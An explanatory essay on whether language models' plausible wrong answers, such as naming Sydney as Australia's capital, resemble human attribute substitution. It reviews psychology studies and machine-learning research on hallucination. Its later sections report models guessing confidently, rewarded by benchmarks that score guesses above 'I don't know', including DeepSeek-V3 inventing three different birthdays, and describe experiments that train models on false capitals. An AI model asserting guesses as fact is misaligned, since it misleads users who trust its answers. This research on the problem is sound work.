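# Plausible wrong answers in language models: do models answer an easier question than the one asked?

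## What is attribute substitution, and how could a language model do it?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Models sometimes give a wrong answer that is of the right type and doesn't seem random. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Sydney is the country's best-known city and, by most counts, its largest, but the capital is Canberra, a much smaller city.

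Psychologists explain human errors of this kind as attribute substitution. A person judges a property that is hard to assess by a related one that comes to mind more easily, usually without noticing. Someone who says "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may have named the country's most famous city instead. It is harder to establish whether a model that says "Sydney" does anything similar, because many processes could produce the same answer.

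The Sydney mistake is only an illustration, since current models usually get this question right. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, answers Canberra in a sample printed in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026). A retrained version also answers Canberra, but then mistakes the capital for Australia's largest city and gives it a population of over 3 million.

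In practice, mostly small or older models make mistakes like naming Sydney as Australia's capital. Ning, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GPT as a Monte Carlo Language Tree*, asked two versions of GPT-neo for the capital of Canada, and both answered Toronto. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, assembled 42 questions about countries and US states whose most populous city is not the capital, such as Illinois, where Chicago is larger than the capital, Springfield. GPT-2, the smallest language model they tested, assigned a higher probability to the big city than to the capital. The largest, Llama-3.1 405B, consistently favoured the capital. The mid-sized OLMo-2 13B favoured the big city partway through its computation but the capital by the end. These tests compared only two candidate answers per question, so a higher probability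 for Chicago than for Springfield does not mean that GPT-2 would have answered Chicago.

### The definition and its three conditions

Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick gave the idea its current form in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel prize lecture (2002), restates their definition. A person sets out to assess one property of an object, the target attribute, but instead uses a related property that comes to mind more readily, the heuristic attribute. For instance, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer by how easily they can think of quick break-ups. People who do this give "a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked".

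In the Sydney example, the target attribute is being the capital, and the heuristic attribute is being a famous large city. The shortcut is useful because the largest city is also the capital in most countries. A person who judged by size would be right about France and Japan but wrong about Australia and Canada.

According to Lee (2019) in *An indirect debiasing method*, Kahneman and Frederick expect attribute substitution when the target attribute is relatively inaccessible, the heuristic attribute is highly accessible, and deliberate reasoning fails to reject the substitution.

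Factual questions may not meet the inaccessibility condition. Kahneman and Frederick do not expect substitution when the answer comes straight from memory, as one's own birthday does, and a capital city seems to be the same kind of fact. The Sydney case therefore qualifies only if the model has trouble retrieving Canberra, which can easily happen. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports on a model that had learned capitals from lines of the form "The capital of X is". When a request ended in those same words, as in "Indeed, the capital of X is", the model produced the right city 99.5% of the time. It did so 3.9% of the time for "X's capital is" and never for the bare label "Capital of X:". The facts were in the model throughout, and most of the difference came from how closely the end of the request matched the training line.

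For people, a heuristic attribute is accessible when it comes to mind with little effort. A language model has no mind, so accessibility needs a measurable stand-in. One candidate is co-occurrence, which is how often two names appear in the same document or passage of the training text. If Sydney appears alongside Australia far more often than Canberra does, the mention of Australia may be enough to make "Sydney" a likely next word, whatever the question was.

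The remaining condition concerns checking. Kahneman describes two modes of thought: a fast, automatic one (System 1) that proposes answers, and a slow, effortful one (System 2) that monitors them, usually rather loosely. A model that answers at once has no separate checking stage. A model that writes out its reasoning first has a chance to catch the mistake. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) includes check questions for a model that has answered that Toronto is the capital of Canada. One is whether, if Toronto were the capital because it is the largest and best-known city, the same reasoning would make New York City the capital of the United States. But extra reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. A trace in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) begins with the correct statement that Athens is the capital of Greece, then expresses doubt and ends with Thessaloniki as the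 answer.

### How a model stores and produces a fact

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Since every token has the same denominator, the denominator drops out of any comparison between two of them. If each city's name is a single token, then

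log p(Canberra) − log p(Sydney) = z(Canberra) − z(Sydney)

and the contest between the two cities comes down to which logit is higher. A lead of 1 for Sydney makes it about 2.7 times as probable as Canberra. Hu and colleagues measured this same difference in log probability, using the first token of each answer.

The logits depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ning and colleagues explain that standard training looks for weights that make each token in a large body of text as probable as possible, given the tokens before it. This objective rewards matching the text, so it rewards truth only so far as the text is true. Facts end up spread through the weights rather than stored in a separate lookup table. Even a very small network can memorize a short list. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a network with about 6,200 weights learned to recite a set of capital cities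 perfectly, while one with about 1,900 scored 8.2%.

Researchers usually describe a stored fact as having a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Australia, capital, Canberra". The relation is meant to stay the same however it is worded. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) lists many ways of asking for the capital relation, from "The capital of {subject} is" to a question about which "metropolis" has been established as the capital. Answering "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital gives the correct object for a different relation, "largest city".

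### Two readings of the Sydney error

Attribute substitution in a model could mean either of two things. The strong reading is that the model works out the answer to a different, identifiable question and reports that answer. This is close to Kahneman's 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which defines the heuristic question as "the simpler question that you answer instead" (quoted by Econlib). A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital would be doing the same thing as when it is asked for Australia's largest city. If it had wrongly learned that Melbourne is the largest city, it should name Melbourne as the capital.

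The weak reading only requires that a correlated property sway the answer, whether or not the model answers another question. When a model is asked for Australia's capital, Sydney's prominence raises its logit, the stored fact about the capital raises Canberra's, and sometimes Sydney's ends up higher. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) draws a parallel of this weaker kind. It compares some hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, to a human memory error in which people who have studied a list of words confidently recall one that wasn't on it but fits with the rest.

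To see how the readings differ, suppose the capital relation adds 5 to Canberra's logit and 1 to Sydney's, while prominence adds 1 to Canberra's and 6 to Sydney's. On the weak reading, the contributions add up and Sydney wins by 7 to 6. If the capital relation added 2 more to Canberra's logit, Canberra would win by 8 to 7. On the strong reading, only prominence counts after the swap, so Sydney wins by 6 to 1, and the extra support for Canberra changes nothing unless it prevents the swap. A real model's computation may not divide up this cleanly, but the readings do predict different behaviour.

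A plausible error alone doesn't show which reading is right, because Sydney is the answer to several questions: it is Australia's largest city, its most famous city, and the capital of New South Wales. Ning and colleagues believe the Toronto error comes from the frequent co-occurrence of "Toronto" and "Canada", which would fit the weak reading, but they did not vary the co-occurrence to check. The text they print from the larger GPT-neo model also mentions "the capital city of the Canadian province of Ontario", which Toronto is, so the model may have switched from the country to the province. A passage in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) is ambiguous in the same way. While trying to place the Sydney Opera House, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B goes through Australian cities and calls Sydney "the capital" without saying of what.

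A confident answer may still come from a shortcut. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes a model confidently linking "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, possibly because it confused her with the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer. A shortcut can also go unnoticed when it gives the correct answer. For example, a model that always named a country's most famous city would get the capital of France right. Wrong answers can also arise without substitution, such as when a model copies a mistake from its training text.

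For almost any wrong answer, someone can afterwards think up a question to which it would be the correct answer, so a claim of attribute substitution needs tests that it could fail. One reader raised this problem in a comment on the Econlib post, asking whether there is any fallacy that substitution could not explain.

### Four tests

1. The heuristic attribute predicts which wrong answer appears. Plausible mistakes come in several kinds. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) builds wrong options for capital questions from the country's largest other cities, the capitals of neighbouring countries, cities with similar spellings and cities that people commonly mistake for the capital. For Australia that would allow Wellington, the capital of New Zealand, as well as Sydney. If fame drives the errors, Sydney should turn up much more often than Wellington,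 and the pattern should hold across many countries. The Thessaloniki trace is a small warning here, since Athens is both the larger and the more famous city. Psychologists have a stricter version, in which separate groups judge the two attributes and the researchers compare the results. With a model, one can ask for the largest city in a separate conversation and see whether the replies match its errors about capitals. A match is still only a correlation, and size, fame and co-occurrence are hard to pull apart.

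2. Changing that attribute changes the answer. An experimenter could make Sydney more or less prominent in the training text while leaving every statement about the capital alone, or could add a misleading cue to the question. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) took the second route with the code-writing model Codex, for instance by requesting a program that adds its inputs under a function name that suggests multiplication. The cue must not simply hand over the answer. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), the prompt can state that the capital of Poland is London before asking for the capital of Poland. A model that then says London may just be following the prompt. Kahneman leaves the nearest human case, anchoring, out of attribute substitution for a similar reason: it makes one particular value of the target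 attribute more accessible and does not bring in another attribute. Experimenters can also work from the other side, as Lee did in making the target attribute more accessible to people, who then made fewer errors.

3. An internal process carries the attribute's influence. Researchers can record a model's intermediate computations and alter them. To pass, they would need to find some part of the computation that responds to Sydney's prominence and raises its logit, and then show that disabling this part shrinks Sydney's lead over Canberra. This is probably the best place to separate the two readings. On the weak reading, any such push will do. The strong reading needs more: the process behind the error should be the one that produces "Sydney" when the question really is about the largest city.

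4. The right answer is available but loses. If nothing in the weights links Australia to Canberra, then "Sydney" is a guess. If the link is there, the error is a recall failure, a mistake on a fact that other tests show the model has stored. A correct answer to a different wording of the question is one sign of this. Another is that the answer is decodable, meaning that a specified method can read it from the model's internal state whether or not the model says it. This test asks for more than the psychological definition does. Hardly anyone has memorised the break-up rate of long-distance couples, and people still substitute when asked about it. So a model that has never learned a country's capital and falls back on its largest city might also be substituting. What a pass rules out is that the model erred because it lacked the fact.

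## What does research on people show about substitution?

### The Linda problem

Much of the evidence for attribute substitution in people comes from judgements of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Respondents ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

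Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable (P(A and B) ≤ P(B)). Most people ranked it higher anyway, a mistake that Tversky and Kahneman call the conjunction fallacy. Among students with no background in statistics, 89% made it, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judged how much Linda resembles a typical feminist bank teller. To check this, they had a separate group of 88 students rank the same statements by resemblance. The average ranks for resemblance and probability had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

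People might also have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their ranking would be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions to rule this out and to make the logic easier to see:

| Version | Respondents | Share favouring the longer statement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
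| Rate each, with the shorter one reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The error became less common, but didn't disappear, when the wording or the respondents' training made the rule easier to apply. The decrease fits the idea that substitution depends on a failure to check.

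These results are less clear on whether people swap one question for another. Tversky and Kahneman describe two ways resemblance can affect the answer, and a correlation between group averages, even one of 0.98, can't separate them. Some people may fail to distinguish the judgement they were asked for from the one that comes naturally, which is close to the strong reading. For others, the natural judgement may bias the required one towards it, as on the weak reading, which Tversky and Kahneman compare to a visual illusion. When two figures in a perspective drawing are the same size on the page, the one that seems farther away looks larger on the page, even though viewers are unlikely to confuse size on the page with size in the scene.

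### Dating and happiness

In *The context paradox in attitude surveys*, Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987) changed how easily one attribute came to mind, whereas the Linda study mostly compared two judgements. In a questionnaire, they asked 180 students at the University of Illinois to rate how happy they were with life in general and with their dating, using the same 11-point scale for both. The correlation between the answers was 0.16 when the general question came first and 0.55 when the dating question came first.

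Students might simply have circled similar numbers on the two scales, so in a second experiment another 180 students wrote down how many dates they went on in a month. The correlation between this number and general happiness was −0.12 when the general question came first and 0.66 when the dating question did. Squaring these correlations shows that dating frequency accounted for about 1% of the variation in happiness ratings in the first case and 44% in the second. The average happiness rating did not change significantly, so the order of the questions affected which students called themselves happy more than how happy the group was overall.

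The correlation of 0.55 in the first experiment is too low for all the students to have answered a question about their dating when asked about their lives. If they had, the two ratings should have been nearly identical. In a third experiment, Strack and colleagues asked students in Mannheim how happy and how satisfied they were with their lives, and the correlation between those answers was 0.91. Perhaps some students in Illinois swapped the questions completely and others not at all. Or dating may have counted for more in everyone's answer. Strack and colleagues give this second explanation, that people based the general answer partly on what they had just been thinking about. Dating is also a real part of life, so giving it some weight isn't a mistake in the way that naming the wrong capital is.

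Another condition shows that people don't always use what comes easily to mind. The dating question still came first, but students read an introduction explaining that the questionnaire would now cover two areas, dating and life in general. The correlation fell to 0.26 in the first experiment and 0.15 in the second. Strack and colleagues attribute this to the rules of ordinary conversation. Someone who has just answered "How is your wife?" will probably take "And how is your family?" to be about the children. On their account, students who saw the two questions as a pair likewise left dating out of the second answer because they had already covered it. How people understand a question can therefore affect their answers as much as what comes easily to mind.

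The effect of question order also varies between surveys. Strack and colleagues cite a survey by Schuman and Presser in which 52.4% of married respondents called themselves "very happy" in general when that question came first. Only 38.1% did when it followed a question about their marriage, even though most of them rated their marriages very happy. According to a critique on the blog Replication Index, a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi found that earlier questions had only a small effect on answers about well-being, with no consistent pattern across studies. The jump from −0.12 to 0.66 is probably much larger than the effect in a typical survey.

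### Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?

The closest human parallel to the Sydney error comes from a study of how to combine people's votes. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) showed 33 people at MIT a statement of the form "X is the capital of Y" for each of the 50 US states. X was always the state's most populous city, so some statements were true and others false. Respondents judged whether each statement was more likely true or false, gave their confidence from 50% to 100%, and estimated the percentage of other people who would say it was true.

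The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most respondents said it was Philadelphia. RetailWire quotes John McCoy, one of the three researchers, as saying that only a third got it right. Those who were wrong were about as confident as those who were right, so giving more weight to confident votes would not have corrected the result.

The predictions were more useful. People who voted yes thought almost everyone would agree with them, while people who voted no expected to be in the minority. As MIT News explains, both groups therefore expected a high share of yes votes, but the actual share was considerably lower. Prelec and colleagues propose choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which in this case was no. They call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

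They show why this should work with a simple model of ideally rational voters. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that the odds are 7 to 5 in favour of Philadelphia being the capital. Everyone also knows that 20 out of 21 people would vote yes if it were the capital, and 2 out of 3 if it weren't. Each voter treats their own vote as a piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence, a yes voter ends up 2/3 sure that Philadelphia is the capital, and a no voter 5/6 sure that it isn't. Their predictions for the share of yes votes are then:

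yes voter: (2/3 × 20/21) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 6/7, or about 86%

no voter: (1/6 × 20/21) + (5/6 × 2/3) = 5/7, or about 71%

Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual share answering "yes" is 2/3, or about 67%. Both groups predicted a higher share, which makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

Prelec and colleagues also build a model for Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The vote is again 67% yes and the confidence levels are the same, but yes voters now predict that 50% will vote yes, and no voters predict 25%. Yes gets a larger share than either group predicted, so it wins. Someone who saw only the votes and the confidence levels could not tell the two cases apart.

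The rule also worked fairly well with real people. Prelec and colleagues gave the 50 statements to two more groups, 51 business students at MIT and 32 students at Princeton. Across the three groups, the rule made 48% fewer mistakes about capitals than a majority vote.

The study provides less evidence about why people chose Philadelphia. Prelec and colleagues suggest that most respondents may remember only that it is a large, historically important city in Pennsylvania and conclude that it must be the capital. That is plausible, but the study did not test it. Every statement named the state's largest city, so nobody judged whether Pittsburgh or Scranton was the capital, and nobody rated how famous the cities were. Someone inclined to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement would also have said yes. The best hint that fame matters is that people who rejected Philadelphia still expected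 most others to choose it. They may have seen why it was a tempting answer, or they may just have thought that other people know little geography.

The study's respondents were also not asked to name the capital. Some who voted yes may have learned about Harrisburg at school and failed to recall it, while others may never have known.

### When relying on fame works

Prelec and colleagues cite research on the recognition heuristic to support their guess about Philadelphia. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, define it as a rule for choosing between two objects. If you recognise only one, you infer that it has the higher value on whatever you are judging. They asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. The Germans had all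 heard of San Diego, but about half had not heard of San Antonio. The Americans knew both cities, so they couldn't use the rule.

A dozen people is a tiny sample, but Goldstein and Gigerenzer also describe a larger study by Ayton and Önkal, in which 50 Turkish students who knew little about English football predicted the results of 32 cup matches. When the students had some familiarity with one team and none with the other, they picked the familiar team in 627 of 662 cases. The Turkish students were right 63% of the time overall, compared with 66% for 54 British students.

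Goldstein and Gigerenzer measure how well the rule works by its recognition validity:

α = R / (R + W)

Here, among pairs with one recognised and one unrecognised object, R is the number for which choosing the recognised object gives the right answer, and W is the number for which it gives the wrong one. If R were 80 and W were 20, α would be 0.8.

Recognising a city's name is evidence that the city is large, because large cities appear in the news more often than small ones and people are more likely to recognise names that appear often. When the question is whether a city is a state capital, people still recognise the names that appear often, but recognition is weaker evidence because newspapers don't mention cities mainly for being capitals. In most US states the largest city isn't the capital. Relying on recognition can therefore work well for judging size but mislead people about state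 capitals.

The recognition heuristic doesn't fully explain the Philadelphia result. It applies to choices between two named objects, but Prelec's respondents saw only one city at a time. It also treats recognition as all-or-nothing, so it makes no prediction for someone who has heard of both Philadelphia and Harrisburg but finds Philadelphia more familiar. Oppenheimer (2003) also points out that most people who recognise Berlin know it is one of Germany's largest cities, so they may be using that knowledge and not recognition alone when they say it is bigger than an unfamiliar town.

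### The Moses illusion

People can also give a wrong answer when they know the relevant fact. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", although in the Bible Noah built the Ark. Erickson and Mattson first studied this in 1981, and Büttner (2002) lists their results in *Moses and the Ark*. In the first experiment, which used four such questions, people failed to notice the wrong name 52.3% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the rate was 26.5%.

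Lack of knowledge explains little of the Moses illusion. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, describe an earlier experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach that tested people's knowledge with undistorted versions of the questions. Excluding cases where people failed this test lowered the rate of the illusion only from 54% to 52%. Cantor and Marsh (2017) give a similar example, in which readers often don't notice when a text calls the Atlantic the largest ocean, even though they later show they know it is the Pacific.

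People are more likely to miss the wrong name when it resembles the right one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Bible, and people are much less likely to be fooled if the question says Nixon. One explanation, from Park and Reder, is that people only roughly compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it matches.

In one respect, the Moses illusion is a better example of the strong reading than Linda is, because "two" is the correct answer to the same question about Noah. But people fooled by it answer as if the question had a different subject, rather than replacing a hard-to-judge attribute with an easier one. The equivalent mistake for the capital of Australia would be to answer "Wellington", the capital of New Zealand. The answer "Sydney" keeps Australia as the subject but fits a different relation, such as largest city.

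### Do people replace the question or notice a conflict?

Kahneman also applies attribute substitution to a well-known arithmetic puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. The bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to work out the ball's price. A common answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

One explanation is that people read "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1". For that easier problem, 10 cents would be correct. If they have completely replaced the question, they should be as confident in their answer as people who were given the easier problem.

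The psychologist Wim De Neys and others argue that people usually notice something is wrong. Beucler and colleagues review studies of this and similar puzzles in which people were less confident when they gave the tempting wrong answer than when they answered control problems without a trap. In some of these studies, people first answered quickly while doing another mental task, which left them little opportunity to reason, and then had unlimited time to reconsider. People were less confident in their wrong answers even when rushed. Those who ended up with the right answer had often given it the first time, so they had not needed slow reasoning to correct a mistake.

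Beucler and colleagues then used the same method for the Moses illusion. In the first of three experiments, 100 people answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word. One asked who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. People who missed the mistake were again less confident than on normal questions, even when they had to hurry. Some people also spotted the mistake straight away. Both tendencies depended on how closely the wrong word was related to the right one. Beucler and colleagues conclude that people can have a correct and an incorrect intuition at the same time, and that the two compete.

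The lower confidence is closer to the weak reading, on which support for the right answer still has an effect after the easier attribute has begun to influence people. But it is indirect evidence. People could be less sure simply because a trick question may be more awkward to read than its control. Average confidence could also drop because a few people noticed the problem, while the rest replaced the question and felt certain. Beucler and colleagues themselves cite work by Mata and colleagues as evidence against the idea that people who get these puzzles wrong sense their error. The studies are evidence that not everyone replaces the question without noticing, but some people may.

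### Is the theory too vague to test?

Gerd Gigerenzer, who developed the recognition heuristic with Goldstein, rejects much of this approach. He argues that researchers can use labels such as "representativeness", Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging by resemblance, to explain almost any result unless someone defines them formally. He also thinks that attributing errors to System 1 doesn't help without a model of what System 1 does. Goldstein and Gigerenzer want heuristics precise enough to run as computer programs. The recognition heuristic meets this standard because it specifies when it applies and which object a person will choose, so an experiment can show it to be wrong.

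Tversky and Kahneman measured resemblance separately, and it predicted which combinations people would overrate. This is the best reply to the objection that substitution could explain any result. They repeated the test with doctors, using lists of possible symptoms. One group of 32 doctors ranked the symptoms by how typical they were of the patient's condition, and others ranked them by probability. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.95 in all five cases. When doctors could directly compare an untypical symptom with the same symptom combined with a typical one, an average of 91% ranked the combination as more likely.

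Gigerenzer also objects to calling the Linda answers errors, because doing so applies a rule of probability without considering the content of the problem. A related defence is that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. Tversky and Kahneman addressed this with a bet that did not use the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and offered $25 if a chosen sequence came up somewhere in 20 rolls. Two of the options were:

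red, green, red, red, red

green, red, green, red, red, red

The shorter sequence must be the better bet, because the longer one contains it. But 65% of the students who played for real money bet on the longer one. It has a higher proportion of green, which makes it look more typical of the die, and 88% of a separate group ranked it as the most representative of the three options.

These experiments show that the theory can be tested, contrary to one criticism of it, but they don't provide the working model that Gigerenzer demanded. The idea of resemblance doesn't specify how much weight people will give it relative to other information, so no one could have used it to predict that rewording the Linda problem would lower the error rate to 57% rather than 20%.

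### Changing the easy attribute

A correlation between an easy attribute and people's errors is useful evidence, but changing the attribute to see whether the answers change is more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman did this in one version of the Linda problem, in which different groups rated different statements from 1 to 9. "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3. The average was 3.9 when the statement added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", although this makes no logical difference. It was 4.5 when the statement said she was both a bank teller and a feminist.

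A 1990 experiment by van Oostendorp and Kok, which Büttner summarises, comes closest to the kind of test the Sydney error would need. Before judging sentences of the Moses type, some people learned to associate words from a sentence's context with the wrong name that would later appear in it. This training strengthened the association without teaching anyone that the false sentence was true. It raised the rate of missed errors from 17% to 32% for names only loosely related to the right one, and from 30% to 44% for closely related names.

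Such experiments need controls for other effects of the change. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* found that a hard-to-read font made people less likely to fall for the Moses illusion, but also less likely to answer the normal version of the question correctly. Without the normal version, the font would have seemed only to make people more careful, when it also made them less willing to trust a correct first answer.

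A similar experiment on capitals could teach people about invented countries. The lessons would mention some cities often and others rarely, but state each country's capital the same number of times. If people then named a city more often as the capital when the lessons had mentioned it more, its prominence would be the cause. Researchers could also ask separately for the largest city and test whether people could pick out the capital from a list. This would help to show whether people had answered a different question or had never learned the capital.

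## What else could produce a plausible wrong answer?

### Guessing when the fact is missing

A model that has never learned a country's capital can still name a city, and its training may reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training makes models guess and that the later stages do little to stop it.

In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to match a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a list of claims about people's birthdays, half of them true. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, and nothing about a name gives the date away. A model that never saw the date in training can't sort the claims, and Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly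 must also write falsehoods:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − two corrections

A model can act as a sorter if we count a claim as true whenever the model gives it a probability greater than one divided by the number of false claims. One correction is small when false claims far outnumber true ones, and the other is small when the model is calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often it is right. Standard pretraining pushes models towards calibration, so the result applies to them even if every sentence in the training text is true.

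To estimate how many facts are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues look at facts that appear in it exactly once, an idea they take from Alan Turing. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet new ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays it saw once indicates how many it never saw, though the ones it saw once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. That version left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

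Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade this way. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

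The survey of benchmarks shows what the tests reward, but not how much those rewards have changed any model. Kalai and colleagues don't think hallucination is inevitable, because a program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

### Why the largest city is a good guess

DeepSeek-V3's three dates had nothing in common because it had nothing to base a guess on. But someone guessing a capital can name the country's largest city and be right for about 157 of the 193 members of the United Nations, or 81%. The exact count depends on where one draws city boundaries. For example, Quezon City has more people than Manila, but both are part of the same metropolitan area.

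With odds like these, guessing can make sense even when mistakes cost points. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models to answer only if their confidence is above some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" would still score zero. A model that always named the largest city would score on average:

threshold of 75%, penalty of 3 points: 0.81 − (0.19 × 3) = 0.24

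threshold of 90%, penalty of 9 points: 0.81 − (0.19 × 9) = −0.90

The guess is worth making in the first case but not in the second.

This strategy always fails on the same countries. It gives Sydney for Australia, Toronto for Canada, Istanbul for Turkey and Casablanca for Morocco, which are the answers that look like attribute substitution. The strategy would score zero on a test made up only of such exceptions, like the 42 questions that Hu and colleagues assembled, even though it works for four countries out of five.

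The largest city in a US state usually isn't the capital, though it may still be the most likely candidate. A rational guesser should therefore be less confident about state capitals than about national ones. A model that was as confident in Chicago for Illinois as in Paris for France would be relying on size more than the evidence justifies.

Guessing explains mistakes about obscure places and mistakes by small models better than it explains a large model's mistake about Australia's capital. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong, and Canberra is often mentioned as the capital.

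### Copying people's mistakes

A model may also say something false because people often write it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that has a high probability in the training text. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing such mistakes, so a better-trained model could make more of them.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. Larger models generally did worse on them than smaller ones from the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The best model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary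 use, because Lin and colleagues picked 437 of the questions after discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right.

TruthfulQA also tested whether the odd style of its questions caused the wrong answers. Larger models did better than smaller ones when one to three words were changed to turn each question into ordinary trivia. Rewording the original questions without changing their meaning hardly affected the scores. Both results fit the explanation that models imitate human misconceptions, since a widespread misconception should survive a change of wording but not a change of topic.

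Models have improved a lot since then. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, reports that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a version with two options per question. Larger models also no longer did worse than smaller ones, apparently even after pretraining alone. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 popular myths, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model each accepted 8% of them, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 22% and GPT-4o 24%. They compare these results with human figures of 63% and 51%.

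Both the myths and their corrections are common on the internet, and models seem able to produce either. Koopman and Zuccon first had a model explain why each statement was a myth, then gave it the explanation and asked again. Only GPT-4o still accepted any of the myths (8%). But asking a model to explain why a statement is a myth tells it that the statement is false, and passages arguing for the myths raised Llama 3.3's acceptance rate to 65%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can argue both sides than that they can tell which side is right.

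Developers rarely publish their training text, so it is hard to trace a mistake to its source. Researchers can get around this by adding false statements to the training text themselves. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 extra training on true and false versions of 52 facts. For example, the capital of France was Paris in the true version and Marseille in the false one.

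| Share of the added text that was false | Share of answers that repeated the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55% |

If pretraining works similarly, models often copy a mistake only when it is nearly as common as the truth. Copying then plausibly explains why models repeat popular myths, but it is less likely to explain why they name Sydney as Australia's capital, because people who write about the capital usually get it right.

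For some countries, though, a model could learn the wrong capital from text that was true when it was written. In at least eight of the 36 exceptions, the largest city was the capital until after 1980. Lagos was Nigeria's capital until 1991, and Yangon was Myanmar's until 2006. Outdated text can't explain the answer "Sydney", because Australia's parliament met in Melbourne before it moved to Canberra in 1927. That makes Sydney a better test of substitution than Lagos.

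Even a thoroughly learned falsehood may not affect everything a model does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on text with 1,000 false statements for each of several countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In a direct comparison, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8–100% of the time. The same models then played a guessing game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best fitted the answers. The rule chose the false capital in only 2.7–21.3% of games, and for six of the eight models it chose the true one in at least 78.9%.

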